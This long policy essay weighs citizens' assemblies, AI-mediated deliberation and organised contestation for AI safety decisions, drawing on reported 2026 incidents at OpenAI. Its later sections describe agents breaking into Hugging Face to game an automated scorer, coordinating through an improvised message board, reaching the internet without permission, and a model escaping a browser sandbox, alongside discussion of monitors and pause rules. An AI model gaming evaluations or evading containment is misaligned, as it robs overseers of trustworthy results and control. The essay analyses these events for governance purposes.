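Lafont's objection is especially strong for some decisions about AI safety. Suppose an assembly sees confidential results on how well a model helps with biological weapons and concludes that the model is safe enough to release. Its members cannot tell anyone else why, so everyone outside the assembly must defer blindly, as they already do to company executives and officials with security clearances. The objection is much weaker against an assembly that sets a general threshold, because it could publish all its reasons.

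### Summaries, platforms and simulated citizens

Deliberation is hard to scale up. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) note in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members, while open comment periods can attract huge numbers of people who never engage with one another. They propose using AI to prompt people to reflect, summarise thousands of contributions and moderate discussion. They also warn that minority views are often under-represented in the text used to train models and in the summaries models produce.

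This is a serious problem for Landemore's first tier, because the summary is the draft constitution. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with a survey of values in 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or individualist than any society. If 2 per cent of people object to something on religious grounds, a secular model may leave their objection out of the summary, and they would have no way of knowing. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* similarly argues that models alone cannot represent humanity because their training data is limited.

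AI summaries should be compared with those of human note-takers, who also leave things out. In an experiment published in 2024, participants often preferred group statements written by an AI system called the Habermas Machine to those written by human mediators. But a statement can please most of a group and still misrepresent a few of its members. To guard against this, organisers could publish the contributions with names removed and have independent groups summarise them with other models and by hand. Weinberg (2026), writing for Carnegie California, argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI, and checks like these would take staff and money that few of them have.

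The company that runs the platform also has power over the result. It would choose the model, word the questions and see the answers first, and it has billions of dollars at stake in some of those answers. Landemore suggests having several models debate, which would leave a record of the positions taken and abandoned, but she acknowledges that a few labs would still control the models. It would be safer for a public body to write the questions and hold the data, while the companies only connected it to their users. Landemore is probably right that no government can reach so many people so fast, so the public body would need the companies' consent, and they could bargain over the terms.

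A more radical idea is to let AI take part in people's place. Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels, in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's series, criticise simulations that replace citizens with an algorithm's version of them. On the deliberative view this criticism is decisive, because even a perfectly accurate simulation would give nobody a chance to hear the reasons for a decision and answer them. Palfrey (2026) argues in *If AI thinks for us, democracy will suffer* that AI cannot decide which outcomes are worth pursuing, and that democracies must keep people involved in deliberation.

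A "pluralistic agent" is an AI agent that interviews a real person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in three experiments at Google DeepMind.

The first used only simulated people. In 1,000 discussions, AI agents wrote policies on AI swarms, which are large groups of agents that act together. Some of their ideas were interesting, such as protecting agents that report misconduct by other agents, much as the law protects human whistleblowers. But the simulated people were so easy to satisfy that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. Real people do not agree about AI that quickly, which is a reason to be cautious about replacing an assembly with simulated citizens.

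The researchers then made the agents divide a budget among four priorities, so that more for one meant less for another. They measured an agent's influence by how close the final budget came to what its simulated person wanted. For example, if the person wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group chose 25 per cent for each, the differences would add up to 40 percentage points. The score is 100 minus half that total, so the agent would score 80.

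Across 5,947 discussions, agents had more influence if they were told to write at length, cooperate less or state preferences as numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also had more influence, while those running on Mistral Large had less. Someone who knew how to instruct an agent, or could pay for a better one, would therefore have more influence in a process that is supposed to give people an equal say. The researchers suggest speaking budgets to address this, but have not tested them. They also lost 53 discussions because models refused to talk about biological research, so a company's content rules could keep a person's representative out of a debate on one of the main risks.

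The third experiment involved 746 Americans recruited online to match the population by age, sex, race and politics. Each tried three ways of setting a budget for AI safety: joining a discussion, sending an agent, and giving their views to a single AI model that wrote the policy alone. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated their satisfaction at 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for agents and 6.1 for the single model. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68 per cent figure comes from a separate questionnaire, and on the 10-point ratings agents closed only a little over half of the gap.

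The people who took part directly talked to four AI agents, not to other people, so the experiment does not show how agents compare with a citizens' assembly. When asked to imagine a discussion with other humans, participants split evenly over whether they would prefer that or an agent. Some felt their agent had represented them well, but one complained that it got "steamrolled", and 80 per cent were at least moderately worried about manipulation. Participants changed their own budgets slightly more when they took part themselves, by an average of 15.4 percentage points, than when an agent represented them, by 13.9. The ratings measure only perceived legitimacy, and a process can feel fair while giving some people more influence than others.

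Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input, not to replace it. They suggest, for example, that agents could discuss sensitive information that companies and governments cannot share with the public. An agent could read a secret evaluation and argue for its owner's views without telling her what it had read. But she could not tell whether it had argued well, or whether the evidence would have changed her mind. She would have to defer to the agent blindly, as Lafont fears people would have to defer to an assembly.

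## The case for organised groups and public challenge over selected panels

A citizens' assembly breaks up once it has reported. If ministers shelve the report, the members have no way to strike, sue or campaign together. A trade union or campaign group can do some of these things and will probably still exist next year. Some theorists therefore think legitimacy depends more on contestation than on orderly discussion among selected citizens. Contestation is the power of people and organised groups to challenge a decision and force an answer or a change.

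### Democracy as a contest

On this view, most people enter politics as members of groups with interests to defend, and they accept defeat because they expect another chance to win. It holds that engineers and advocates of assemblies are both wrong to see democracy as a way of solving problems. Engineers want to add up what individuals already believe, and advocates of assemblies want individuals to reason their way to the common good. Neither group gives parties, unions or churches much of a role.

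This criticism is a little unfair to deliberative democrats. Jane Mansbridge and colleagues argued in 2010 that people may bring their self-interest into deliberation, as long as they treat one another fairly. The criticism applies better to AI companies, which have paid for a lot of research on assemblies and opinion-gathering but much less on unions.

David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes a contest over the formula that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but patients and donor families forced their way in. An early proposal to maximise the years of life gained would have favoured younger patients, and its opponents got it changed. The compromise took a decade and gave few people everything they wanted, but most of those involved could accept it. Like a risk threshold for AI, the formula looked technical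 but helped to decide who might die. However, there may not be ten years to settle such questions for frontier AI.

*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) summarises the political theorist Chantal Mouffe's view that every consensus excludes somebody, and that democratic politics should turn enemies into adversaries who share democratic principles but disagree about what they mean. On this view, even an assembly's unanimous agreement on how much danger a model may pose would leave somebody out.

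In the late 1990s, the political philosopher Philip Pettit gave an argument for why contestation should confer legitimacy. Elections protect majorities from rulers, but a minority that always loses is still at the majority's mercy unless it can challenge particular decisions before an impartial body. He compared voters to authors and challengers to editors. The comparison shows a limit of contestation. Editors work on a text someone else has written, so people who can only object to a developer's threshold have less say than people who help set it.

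### What contestability demands of companies

Cohen and Suzor (2024) apply these ideas to AI companies in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*. They argue that the public can contest a company's decisions only if people can organise, power is divided, and information comes from more than one source.

Campaigners often need a personal contact or a public scandal to get a company's attention. Cohen and Suzor want companies to pay for outsiders' participation and to admit groups under published criteria, not by invitation. Groups should also be able to negotiate the rules, because the right to complain when a company breaks its rules is of little use if the rules are bad.

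Dividing power means giving some people inside and around a company enough independence to obstruct it. Cohen and Suzor cite a pharmaceutical industry arrangement in which a production manager can overrule quality control only if the chief executive personally signs off. An AI company could require the same before anyone overrules its safety team. The people who check the company also need protection from dismissal. Google scrapped an AI ethics board after employees objected to some of its members. Most of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones without consulting them.

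OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 shows that a formal division of power may not be enough. The nonprofit board, which was supposed to put the company's public mission first, dismissed Sam Altman. Investors objected, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Cohen and Suzor point out that the board never gave clear reasons, so outsiders could not tell whether it was protecting the public.

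To give the public access to information, Cohen and Suzor propose published audits with limited redactions, public reporting of incidents, and something like a freedom-of-information law for companies. Companies would object that this exposes trade secrets. Cohen and Suzor reply that governments keep secrets too, but under rules that people can see and challenge.

### Rights to information and appeal

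California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which gives outsiders something to check. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards that its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the company believed this model could not do so, but said it had no definitive way to measure that ability.

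By September, Midas was alleging at least three breaches that year. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* reports that OpenAI promised in May to rate new models from one to three on four kinds of risk, including loss of control. Midas said it could not find these ratings for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said it had assessed both models under a different framework. The penalty for a breach is at most $1 million, a small sum for OpenAI.

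Midas could make these allegations only because the law had required OpenAI to publish its promises, but nobody had to rule on the allegations. In February the attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. Abiri thinks people accept authority more readily when they can get a "credible second look", with an impartial reviewer, a timetable, reasons and a remedy. SB 53 gives Midas none of these. The Clean Air Act is stronger because anyone who gives 60 days' notice can sue a polluter if the government has not acted. A similar clause in an AI law would let watchdogs take their allegations to court, although federal courts would still require them to show a concrete injury.

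European data protection law lets people demand human review of some fully automated decisions, such as a refused loan, but these rights of appeal do little against catastrophic risk. Cohen and Suzor note that group lawsuits also work poorly against novel risks, since courts often require proof of a specific injury and of who caused it.

### Unions and campaign groups

In April 2025 more than 50 nonprofits, foundations and labour groups petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition* (2025). The following month OpenAI said its nonprofit would stay in control, and attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In September the two attorneys general told OpenAI's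 board that its revised plan was still "subject to review" and pressed it on safety, according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*. In October they let the restructuring go ahead on conditions, including that a safety committee could halt a model's release.

This is probably the best example so far of organised pressure changing how a frontier developer governs itself. The petition's contribution is hard to isolate, because Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over the same plan and former employees were also objecting. The campaigners had no power over OpenAI themselves, so they needed an official who did, and he had that power only because OpenAI had started as a charity. The same petition against an ordinary company would have had much less legal force behind it.

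Unions can act without an official if their members can stop work. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract under which studios cannot require them to use AI. The studios needed writers, but people at risk from an engineered pandemic have nothing that a developer needs. Cohen and Suzor report that technology companies pay more attention to groups that bring in a lot of revenue.

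The developers' own employees have far more leverage. In 2023 OpenAI's staff used it to force the board, which was meant to protect the public, to restore Altman. In September 2026 AI company employees tried to use it for caution by calling for an international slowdown. But these employees are well-paid specialists, and many own shares in the companies, so they are an odd choice to represent everyone else.

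### Public red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone malicious does, and public red-teaming lets outsiders take part. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2023, more than 2,000 people tried to make leading developers' chatbots misbehave, in an exercise the White House supported.

Such events can give developers examples of failures to turn into test data and error rates, and give participants a chance to discuss what counts as harm and who should answer for it. Adversarial Nibbler, a competition to find prompts that make image generators produce harmful pictures, mostly served to collect examples of failures. A 2024 event in Tulsa's Greenwood district put more emphasis on discussion, combining tests of AI with conversations about its uses in Black residents' lives.

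Developers find it hard to deny a harmful answer that they can reproduce, but they are usually free to leave it unfixed. Organisers also choose what people may test. Some participants have worried that companies were collecting valuable data from them while appearing to listen. People who test models without permission risk losing their accounts or being sued, because American law does not specifically protect good-faith research of this kind.

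Computer security researchers have a better way to get a response. They report a flaw to the company privately, then publish it after a deadline, often 45 or 90 days later. The deadline gives the company a reason to act, so the researcher is challenging the company rather than just doing unpaid work for it. This works less well for a model that helps with biological weapons, because if the developer cannot fix the flaw in time, publishing it would endanger the public more than the company.

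### Pooled reports from users

After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in April 2025, users posted examples of it flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, think the posts worked partly by luck, because they were funny or alarming enough to spread. Reddit threads about people who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation did not prompt a similarly quick change. They suggest that this problem was harder to fix, and that a collection of individual stories is less persuasive than evidence of a pattern.

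Dai and colleagues propose permanent systems that would collect reports from anyone affected by a particular AI product and look for such patterns. An administrator would decide in advance what pattern should trigger action. The administrator might be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body.

Two American reporting systems show why it matters what triggers a response. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from patterns in the complaints. In the national vaccine reporting system, officials investigate if a side effect appears unusually often, but they do not try to resolve each case. The system's data helped establish that heart inflammation after Covid vaccination mainly affected younger men. A reporting system for AI would need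 both features to give individuals an answer and change the product.

Reports can mislead because some people complain more readily than others. A bank's loan software might draw 200 complaints, 70 of them from a group that makes up 20 per cent of applicants. If everyone suffered and reported problems at the same rate, about 40 complaints would come from that group, and 70 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. But if its members were twice as likely to report the same problem, their expected share would be 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or a third. That would be about 67 complaints, so 70 would be unremarkable. One method that Dai and colleagues describe deals with this by assuming a limit on how far reporting rates can differ, so its conclusion depends on whether that assumption is right.

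People may also flood the system with false reports, or never hear that it exists. If the developer runs the system, it can bury the findings, though it can also fix its product. An outside body can publish the findings but cannot make the developer act, and it may run out of money. For example, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, used volunteers' data to show that YouTube recommended many of the videos they regretted watching. YouTube responded in public but never said whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

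### Whether the loudest groups win

Organised groups do not represent the public, because their members choose themselves and their leaders may be more radical than the members. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) implies that a few companies that each stand to gain billions will organise easily, while millions of people who each face a small risk will mostly leave the work to someone else. AI fits this pattern. In August 2025, technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. No group of people worried about pandemics had raised a similar amount.

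Defenders of contestation can answer that a challenger does not need to be representative. If OpenAI broke its own safety framework, it does not matter how many members Midas has. This argument is convincing when a group demands an answer or the enforcement of an existing rule. It is much less convincing when a group demands a new rule, because its members then want their own view of acceptable risk to apply to everybody.

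Cohen and Suzor reply that banning organised influence only hides it. They cite a study of online participation in Madrid and Taiwan, where well-connected citizens learned to exploit the rules of processes designed for individuals. Recognising groups openly would at least let others see who is pushing for what. It wouldn't make the groups equally strong, though, so a government that relied on public challenge would also have to fund the weaker side and limit what the stronger side can spend.

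### When a challenge comes too late

The July attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its models, so no user could have reported a problem first. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a multistate letter about three weeks after the attack, and California sued after four months. By then, at least eight other states were suing over harm that they blamed on ChatGPT, including suicides, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

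California's suit seeks to prevent future harm as well as address past harm. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants a court to order changes, arguing that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. No court has ruled yet. An order could prevent a worse incident if California wins, but the state sued only after a real attack.

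Where a disaster may come without a smaller one first, public challenge would have to start earlier. The waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require could also serve as a period for objections. The developer would publish its threshold and a summary of its tests at the start, and a regulator would have to answer substantial objections before the wait ended. Groups could then challenge a lax threshold or a weak test in time, although they could not assess results that were too dangerous to publish. The power to object can also do harm. Californians have used their state's environmental review law to delay badly needed housing, and a company could use an AI law to delay a competitor.

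### Combining challenge with deliberation

Cohen and Suzor want contestation alongside deliberation, and Abiri sees mini-publics as one part of a system that also includes legislatures, courts and civil society. Campaign groups know what is going wrong, so they could help the members of a mini-public, who may not know what to ask. Those members are chosen by lot, which gives them a better claim to speak for the population than campaign groups, who have no mandate to settle the matter for everyone.

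Ireland's assembly on abortion combined a selected panel with organised groups to some extent. Campaigners on both sides addressed the members, then fought the referendum that followed. For AI, a petition with enough signatures could oblige a government to put a question to an assembly, such as whether to ban superintelligence. Opposing groups could each choose some of the witnesses. After the assembly voted, the groups could hold ministers to their promise to respond, and take them to court if a statute required a response.

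Cohen and Suzor suggest letting members of technical standards bodies publish dissenting opinions, and an assembly could do the same. Members who wanted a ban could then say so instead of settling for a compromise that others at their table would accept, and campaigners outside could take up their arguments. This fits Lafont's view that mini-publics should start public debates rather than end them, although someone who thinks the assembly has spoken for the public might call it obstruction.

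## Which safety decisions depend on public values, and which on expertise, speed or secrecy

A citizens' assembly is much better placed to answer some questions about AI than others. Its members can say how much danger they are willing to live with, but they can't work out which software flaw let an AI agent onto the internet, or meet in the minutes before somebody has to shut the agent down.

### What goes into a risk threshold

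A risk threshold depends on an estimate of how likely a harm is and a judgement about how much to give up to avoid it. Suppose a country of 50 million people is deciding whether to allow a new kind of AI model, and everyone accepts the following estimates. If the country allows it, there is a one in 10,000 chance each year that somebody will use the model to kill a million people. If it doesn't, 100 people will die each year for lack of a treatment the model would have discovered.

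The expected number of deaths is the same either way, because a one in 10,000 chance of a million deaths averages out to 100. If the deaths fall at random, each resident's risk is also the same, at one in 500,000 a year.

Supporters of the model can point out that it has a 99 per cent chance of killing nobody over a century (0.9999<sup>100</sup>), while a ban would certainly result in 10,000 deaths. Opponents can answer that a society can absorb 100 scattered deaths a year but might never recover from losing a million people at once. Experts could estimate how many more people would die in the aftermath and add them to the toll. But even if the totals were equal again, people could reasonably disagree about whether one huge loss is worse than many small ones, and further research on the model would not settle that disagreement.

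Governments have given different answers for other dangers. Dutch guidance on chemical plants long held that an accident killing ten times as many people should be 100 times less likely, while British officials have generally asked that it be ten times less likely. The Dutch rule in effect squares the number of deaths. By that measure, the model's risk is 10,000 times worse than an accident that kills 100 people every year, while on the British approach the two are equal. The two countries disagreed about how much weight to give large accidents, not about the technical facts of explosions.

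OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains similar choices. The company counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. If we read that as 2,000 deaths or $200 billion, one death counts the same as $100 million in damage, several times the value American transport officials use to decide whether a safer road is worth its cost. OpenAI also tracks only dangers whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it handles political persuasion outside the framework because it does not meet the criteria. People who worry more about propaganda than about cyberattacks might have chosen different criteria.

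Under the framework, OpenAI may release a dangerous model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the company gives no figure for what is sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision.

### Why facts and values are hard to separate

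An expert could still doubt that the public can supply the values while specialists supply the estimates. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists must decide how much evidence they need to accept a claim, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no poison than that a batch of belt buckles contains no defective ones.

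On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the highest danger level in its framework. It had not established that Astra was Critical, but it paused some work anyway. That was a judgement about which mistake would be worse, and probably a correct one.

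Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and let others decide what to do about them. This works well when the probabilities are well supported. But if one expert puts the yearly chance of the million-death disaster at one in 1,000 and another at one in 100,000, the expected toll is either 1,000 or 10 deaths a year, and whoever chooses which estimate to present has already influenced the decision. Experts are right that the line between facts and values is blurred, but this makes it harder to justify leaving the public out, because specialists are making value judgements even when their work seems purely technical.

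The other expert objection is that lay values need technical framing before anyone can act on them. An assembly might conclude that AI should never become too clever for people to supervise. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, proposes limits of roughly this kind, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published scores. If an assembly endorsed such a limit without knowing this, models might keep getting cleverer without exceeding it. Its members would need help from experts, preferably ones who do not work for OpenAI.

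Translating public values into usable criteria can also lose many of them. *The urban right to AI* describes a Montreal project that worked with 30 community organisations to improve AI-generated images of public spaces. The project reduced 634 concepts from the communities to six criteria, then used people's preferences between images to train a model. The training seems to have helped, since residents at a later workshop favoured the trained model in 700 of 2,100 judgements and the original in 300, but they were neutral in the other 1,100. Anyone who reduced hundreds of public concerns about AI safety to six criteria would have a great deal of influence.

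The wording of a question can change the answer. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When one programme was described as certain to save 200 people, 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble with the same expected toll, but only 22 per cent did when it was described as certain to let 400 die. An assembly comparing 100 certain deaths with a small chance of a million would be open to the same effect. So would experts, since a 1982 study found that doctors choosing between cancer treatments were no less susceptible than patients. Organisers could show members both wordings and ask them to explain any change of mind.

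### AI exceptionalism

Annette Zimmermann thinks people exaggerate how much expertise they need to form a worthwhile opinion about AI's future. She uses "AI exceptionalism" for the belief that AI is so uniquely complex that ordinary citizens cannot form one. Her students tend to begin her AI ethics classes feeling that they don't know enough. She reports that within a few weeks they can discuss algorithmic bias, privacy and whether AI could have moral status, and can see that choosing a mathematical goal also means choosing values.

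She concludes that reasoning about AI's place in society requires competence but not deep expertise, and that the wider public can acquire that competence too. The questions she has in mind include whether long-term or short-term safety risks should come first, and whether safety should take priority over personal autonomy.

University students who chose a class taught by a philosopher are not typical of the public, and testing what ordinary people learn in shorter exercises would give better evidence. But her conclusion is plausible because we already trust lay people with complicated subjects, as when jurors who don't know how to operate decide whether a surgeon was negligent.

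Zimmermann's argument that AI is not uniquely difficult shows that lay people could take part in decisions about it, but not that they must. It also suggests that AI may have no special need for public participation. People who are content to let an elected government and its advisers regulate medicines could favour the same arrangement for AI.

### Four tasks

One proposal mentioned earlier would have citizens' assemblies state the values that guide AI governance and review conduct afterwards. Specialists would diagnose incidents, and officials would handle emergencies within limits that an assembly had helped to set.

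The events at OpenAI between June and September 2026 are a good test because they involved all four tasks and unfolded at very different speeds.

| Decision | Time involved | What it mainly required |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to pause a run after a serious alert | 30 minutes, under a rule announced in August | Technical judgement and a rule about doubtful cases |
| Whether Astra might be Critical | A few days of tests and an overnight conclusion | Technical judgement and caution |
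| When to restart paused training | Two weeks for some runs, longer for the largest | Technical checks and a view of acceptable risk |
| Whether Astra was safe enough to release | 25 days after the first warning | Technical evidence and a view of acceptable risk |
| What happened in the Hugging Face attack | Just over five weeks from discovery to full reports | Specialist investigation |

### Diagnosing the attack

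The July attack on Hugging Face grew out of a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) published preliminary findings that its models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, then studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. Forlini (2026) reports that they found instead that the agents already knew how to produce the answers. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had not earned.

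About 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and specialists needed weeks to correct OpenAI's first account. A hundred people picked by lottery could not have corrected it, so the claim that diagnosis belongs to specialists seems right.

Deciding what the specialists should investigate is less technical. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool had already alerted the company on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through its network. The staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. A month before the alert, an internal team had noticed agents using the board and reaching the internet without permission.

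OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing these warnings in its own report, but the outside reviewers' remit excluded the decisions that the public would most want someone independent to examine. An assembly could have asked for a wider remit even if its members could not read the transcripts.

### Setting limits before an emergency

Emergencies leave no time for public deliberation. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured network setting. The company's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, and that it can now stop a research workload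 within 35 seconds of an order.

But staff can act this fast partly because someone has already decided what they should do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule for alerts about likely breaches of a critical security boundary. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which is a choice an assembly could make. If a similar rule had applied on 27 June, the staff on call would have needed evidence that the agents' behaviour was harmless to let it continue, and the attack might not have happened.

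Under such a rule, monitored work would need roughly 20 per cent more computing, by OpenAI's estimate, and false alarms would interrupt harmless research. Suppose a lab carries out 10,000 runs, of which 10 are dangerous, and its monitor catches 99 per cent of the dangerous runs but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It will stop about 10 dangerous runs and 100 harmless ones. Engineers can measure these rates and try to improve them. An assembly could reasonably decide whether preventing one escape justifies ten needless interruptions, because the answer depends on how much people value faster progress and how much they fear an attack.

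Limits set in advance also have to cover events nobody has imagined. Few people would have thought in the spring to forbid agents from using a software repository as a message board. A rule against "unauthorised communication" would have covered it, but staff have to decide what such a general rule forbids.

OpenAI's framework has the same difficulty. It calls for the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it paused some work on the model and continued the rest under stricter controls. OpenAI could argue that the halt did not apply because Astra had not been shown to be Critical. An assembly that wanted a firmer limit would have to state what should happen when a model's status is in doubt, and who outside the company decides whether it is in doubt.

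### Deciding whether Astra was safe enough

On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026). This means Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra had scored 100 per cent on an existing test, but it might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. In expert-led trials, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. Lay people could contribute very little to this technical part of the decision.

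In the same announcement, OpenAI said that its safeguards were good enough for Astra's release. In tests that tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards may catch many of the roughly one in 12 requests that Astra didn't refuse, and OpenAI planned to limit access to the most advanced abilities. Another test tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems when they should have been solving a task. Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of cases and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but even if a model behaves well in 100 independent tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

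Security specialists can interpret these numbers, but that doesn't settle whether the remaining danger is worth accepting. Releasing Astra helps people who defend computer systems find flaws sooner, but it also exposes hospitals and banks to attacks by anyone who gets past the safeguards. Most of their patients and customers will never have used the model.

Speed was not much of an obstacle here. Nobody outside OpenAI forced it to decide by 1 September, and its largest training run stayed on hold until 28 August. A new assembly could not have recruited its members in 25 days, but a standing panel could have met. Better still, an assembly could have decided months earlier how much extra risk of cyberattack to accept in return for better defences, and left specialists to judge whether Astra met that standard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model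 moves from research to internal use and again before public release. Those reviews would be natural points to apply a public standard. But waiting would have left defenders without the model for longer, and OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost".

OpenAI accepts that some decisions belong to the public. It says "society must answer" the question of how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. It also says that whether to pursue fully autonomous self-improvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. But InfoCom notes that OpenAI's proposal on superintelligence leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

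According to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, Sam Altman thinks that monitoring and alignment will limit progress in the near term, and that society will "soon" have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. This would involve the public too late, because OpenAI had already decided in September how much danger from Astra other people should bear.

### Reviewing conduct afterwards

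Juries regularly decide questions like whether OpenAI's staff acted reasonably on 27 June. In an American negligence case, jurors hear from experts on both sides and then decide whether a company took the care people are entitled to expect. This supports the claim that an assembly could review conduct.

But reviewers would need some protection from hindsight. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. An assembly that had read about the July attack would probably find the June alert alarming. Its members should also see other alerts from the same months that came to nothing, so they could judge what the staff knew when allowing the evaluation to continue.

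An assembly also has no power to make a company hand over documents, whereas Alabama's attorney general does. Axios reports that his office sent OpenAI a subpoena in August. It therefore makes sense for professional investigators to gather the evidence and for the assembly's lay members to judge it, as a jury does in a trial.

### Secrets and lay judgement

Some of the evidence would be secret, at least for a while. While testing Astra, OpenAI discovered that the model had found and used two previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI was still reporting to the software's maintainers on 1 September. Publishing the flaws before they were fixed would have helped attackers. Unlike instructions for making a biological weapon, which stay dangerous, details of a software flaw usually stop being dangerous once people have installed the fix. An assembly that reviews such an incident a year later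 can therefore see much more than the public could at the time.

Companies also keep secrets for other reasons. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report on the July attack omitted the instructions its researchers had given the agents. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI knew its agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring but chose not to disclose it, and later said this was not a security incident. In September the company began using a new process to publish reports of misbehaviour. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* says that simple cases should appear within six or 12 business days, while complex ones can take longer. OpenAI still decides which timetable applies to each case, so outsiders cannot tell whether a delay protects the public or the company.

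Lay people can handle secrets, as some court cases show. In 2014 and 2015, two London juries heard much of the terrorism case against Erol Incedal behind closed doors, and the judge forbade the jurors to reveal what they had heard. The second jury acquitted him of the main charge, and the public still cannot fully assess why. In American federal trials, jurors do not need security clearances, and a 1980 law lets judges replace classified documents with summaries if the defendant can still mount substantially the same defence.

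A full assembly would be more likely to leak a secret than a jury because it has more members. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 11 per cent for 12 jurors and 63 per cent for 100 assembly members. But an assembly can set a threshold for biological risk without seeing secret instructions for an attack, as long as its members know roughly how much a model raises the chance of one and how sure the experts are.

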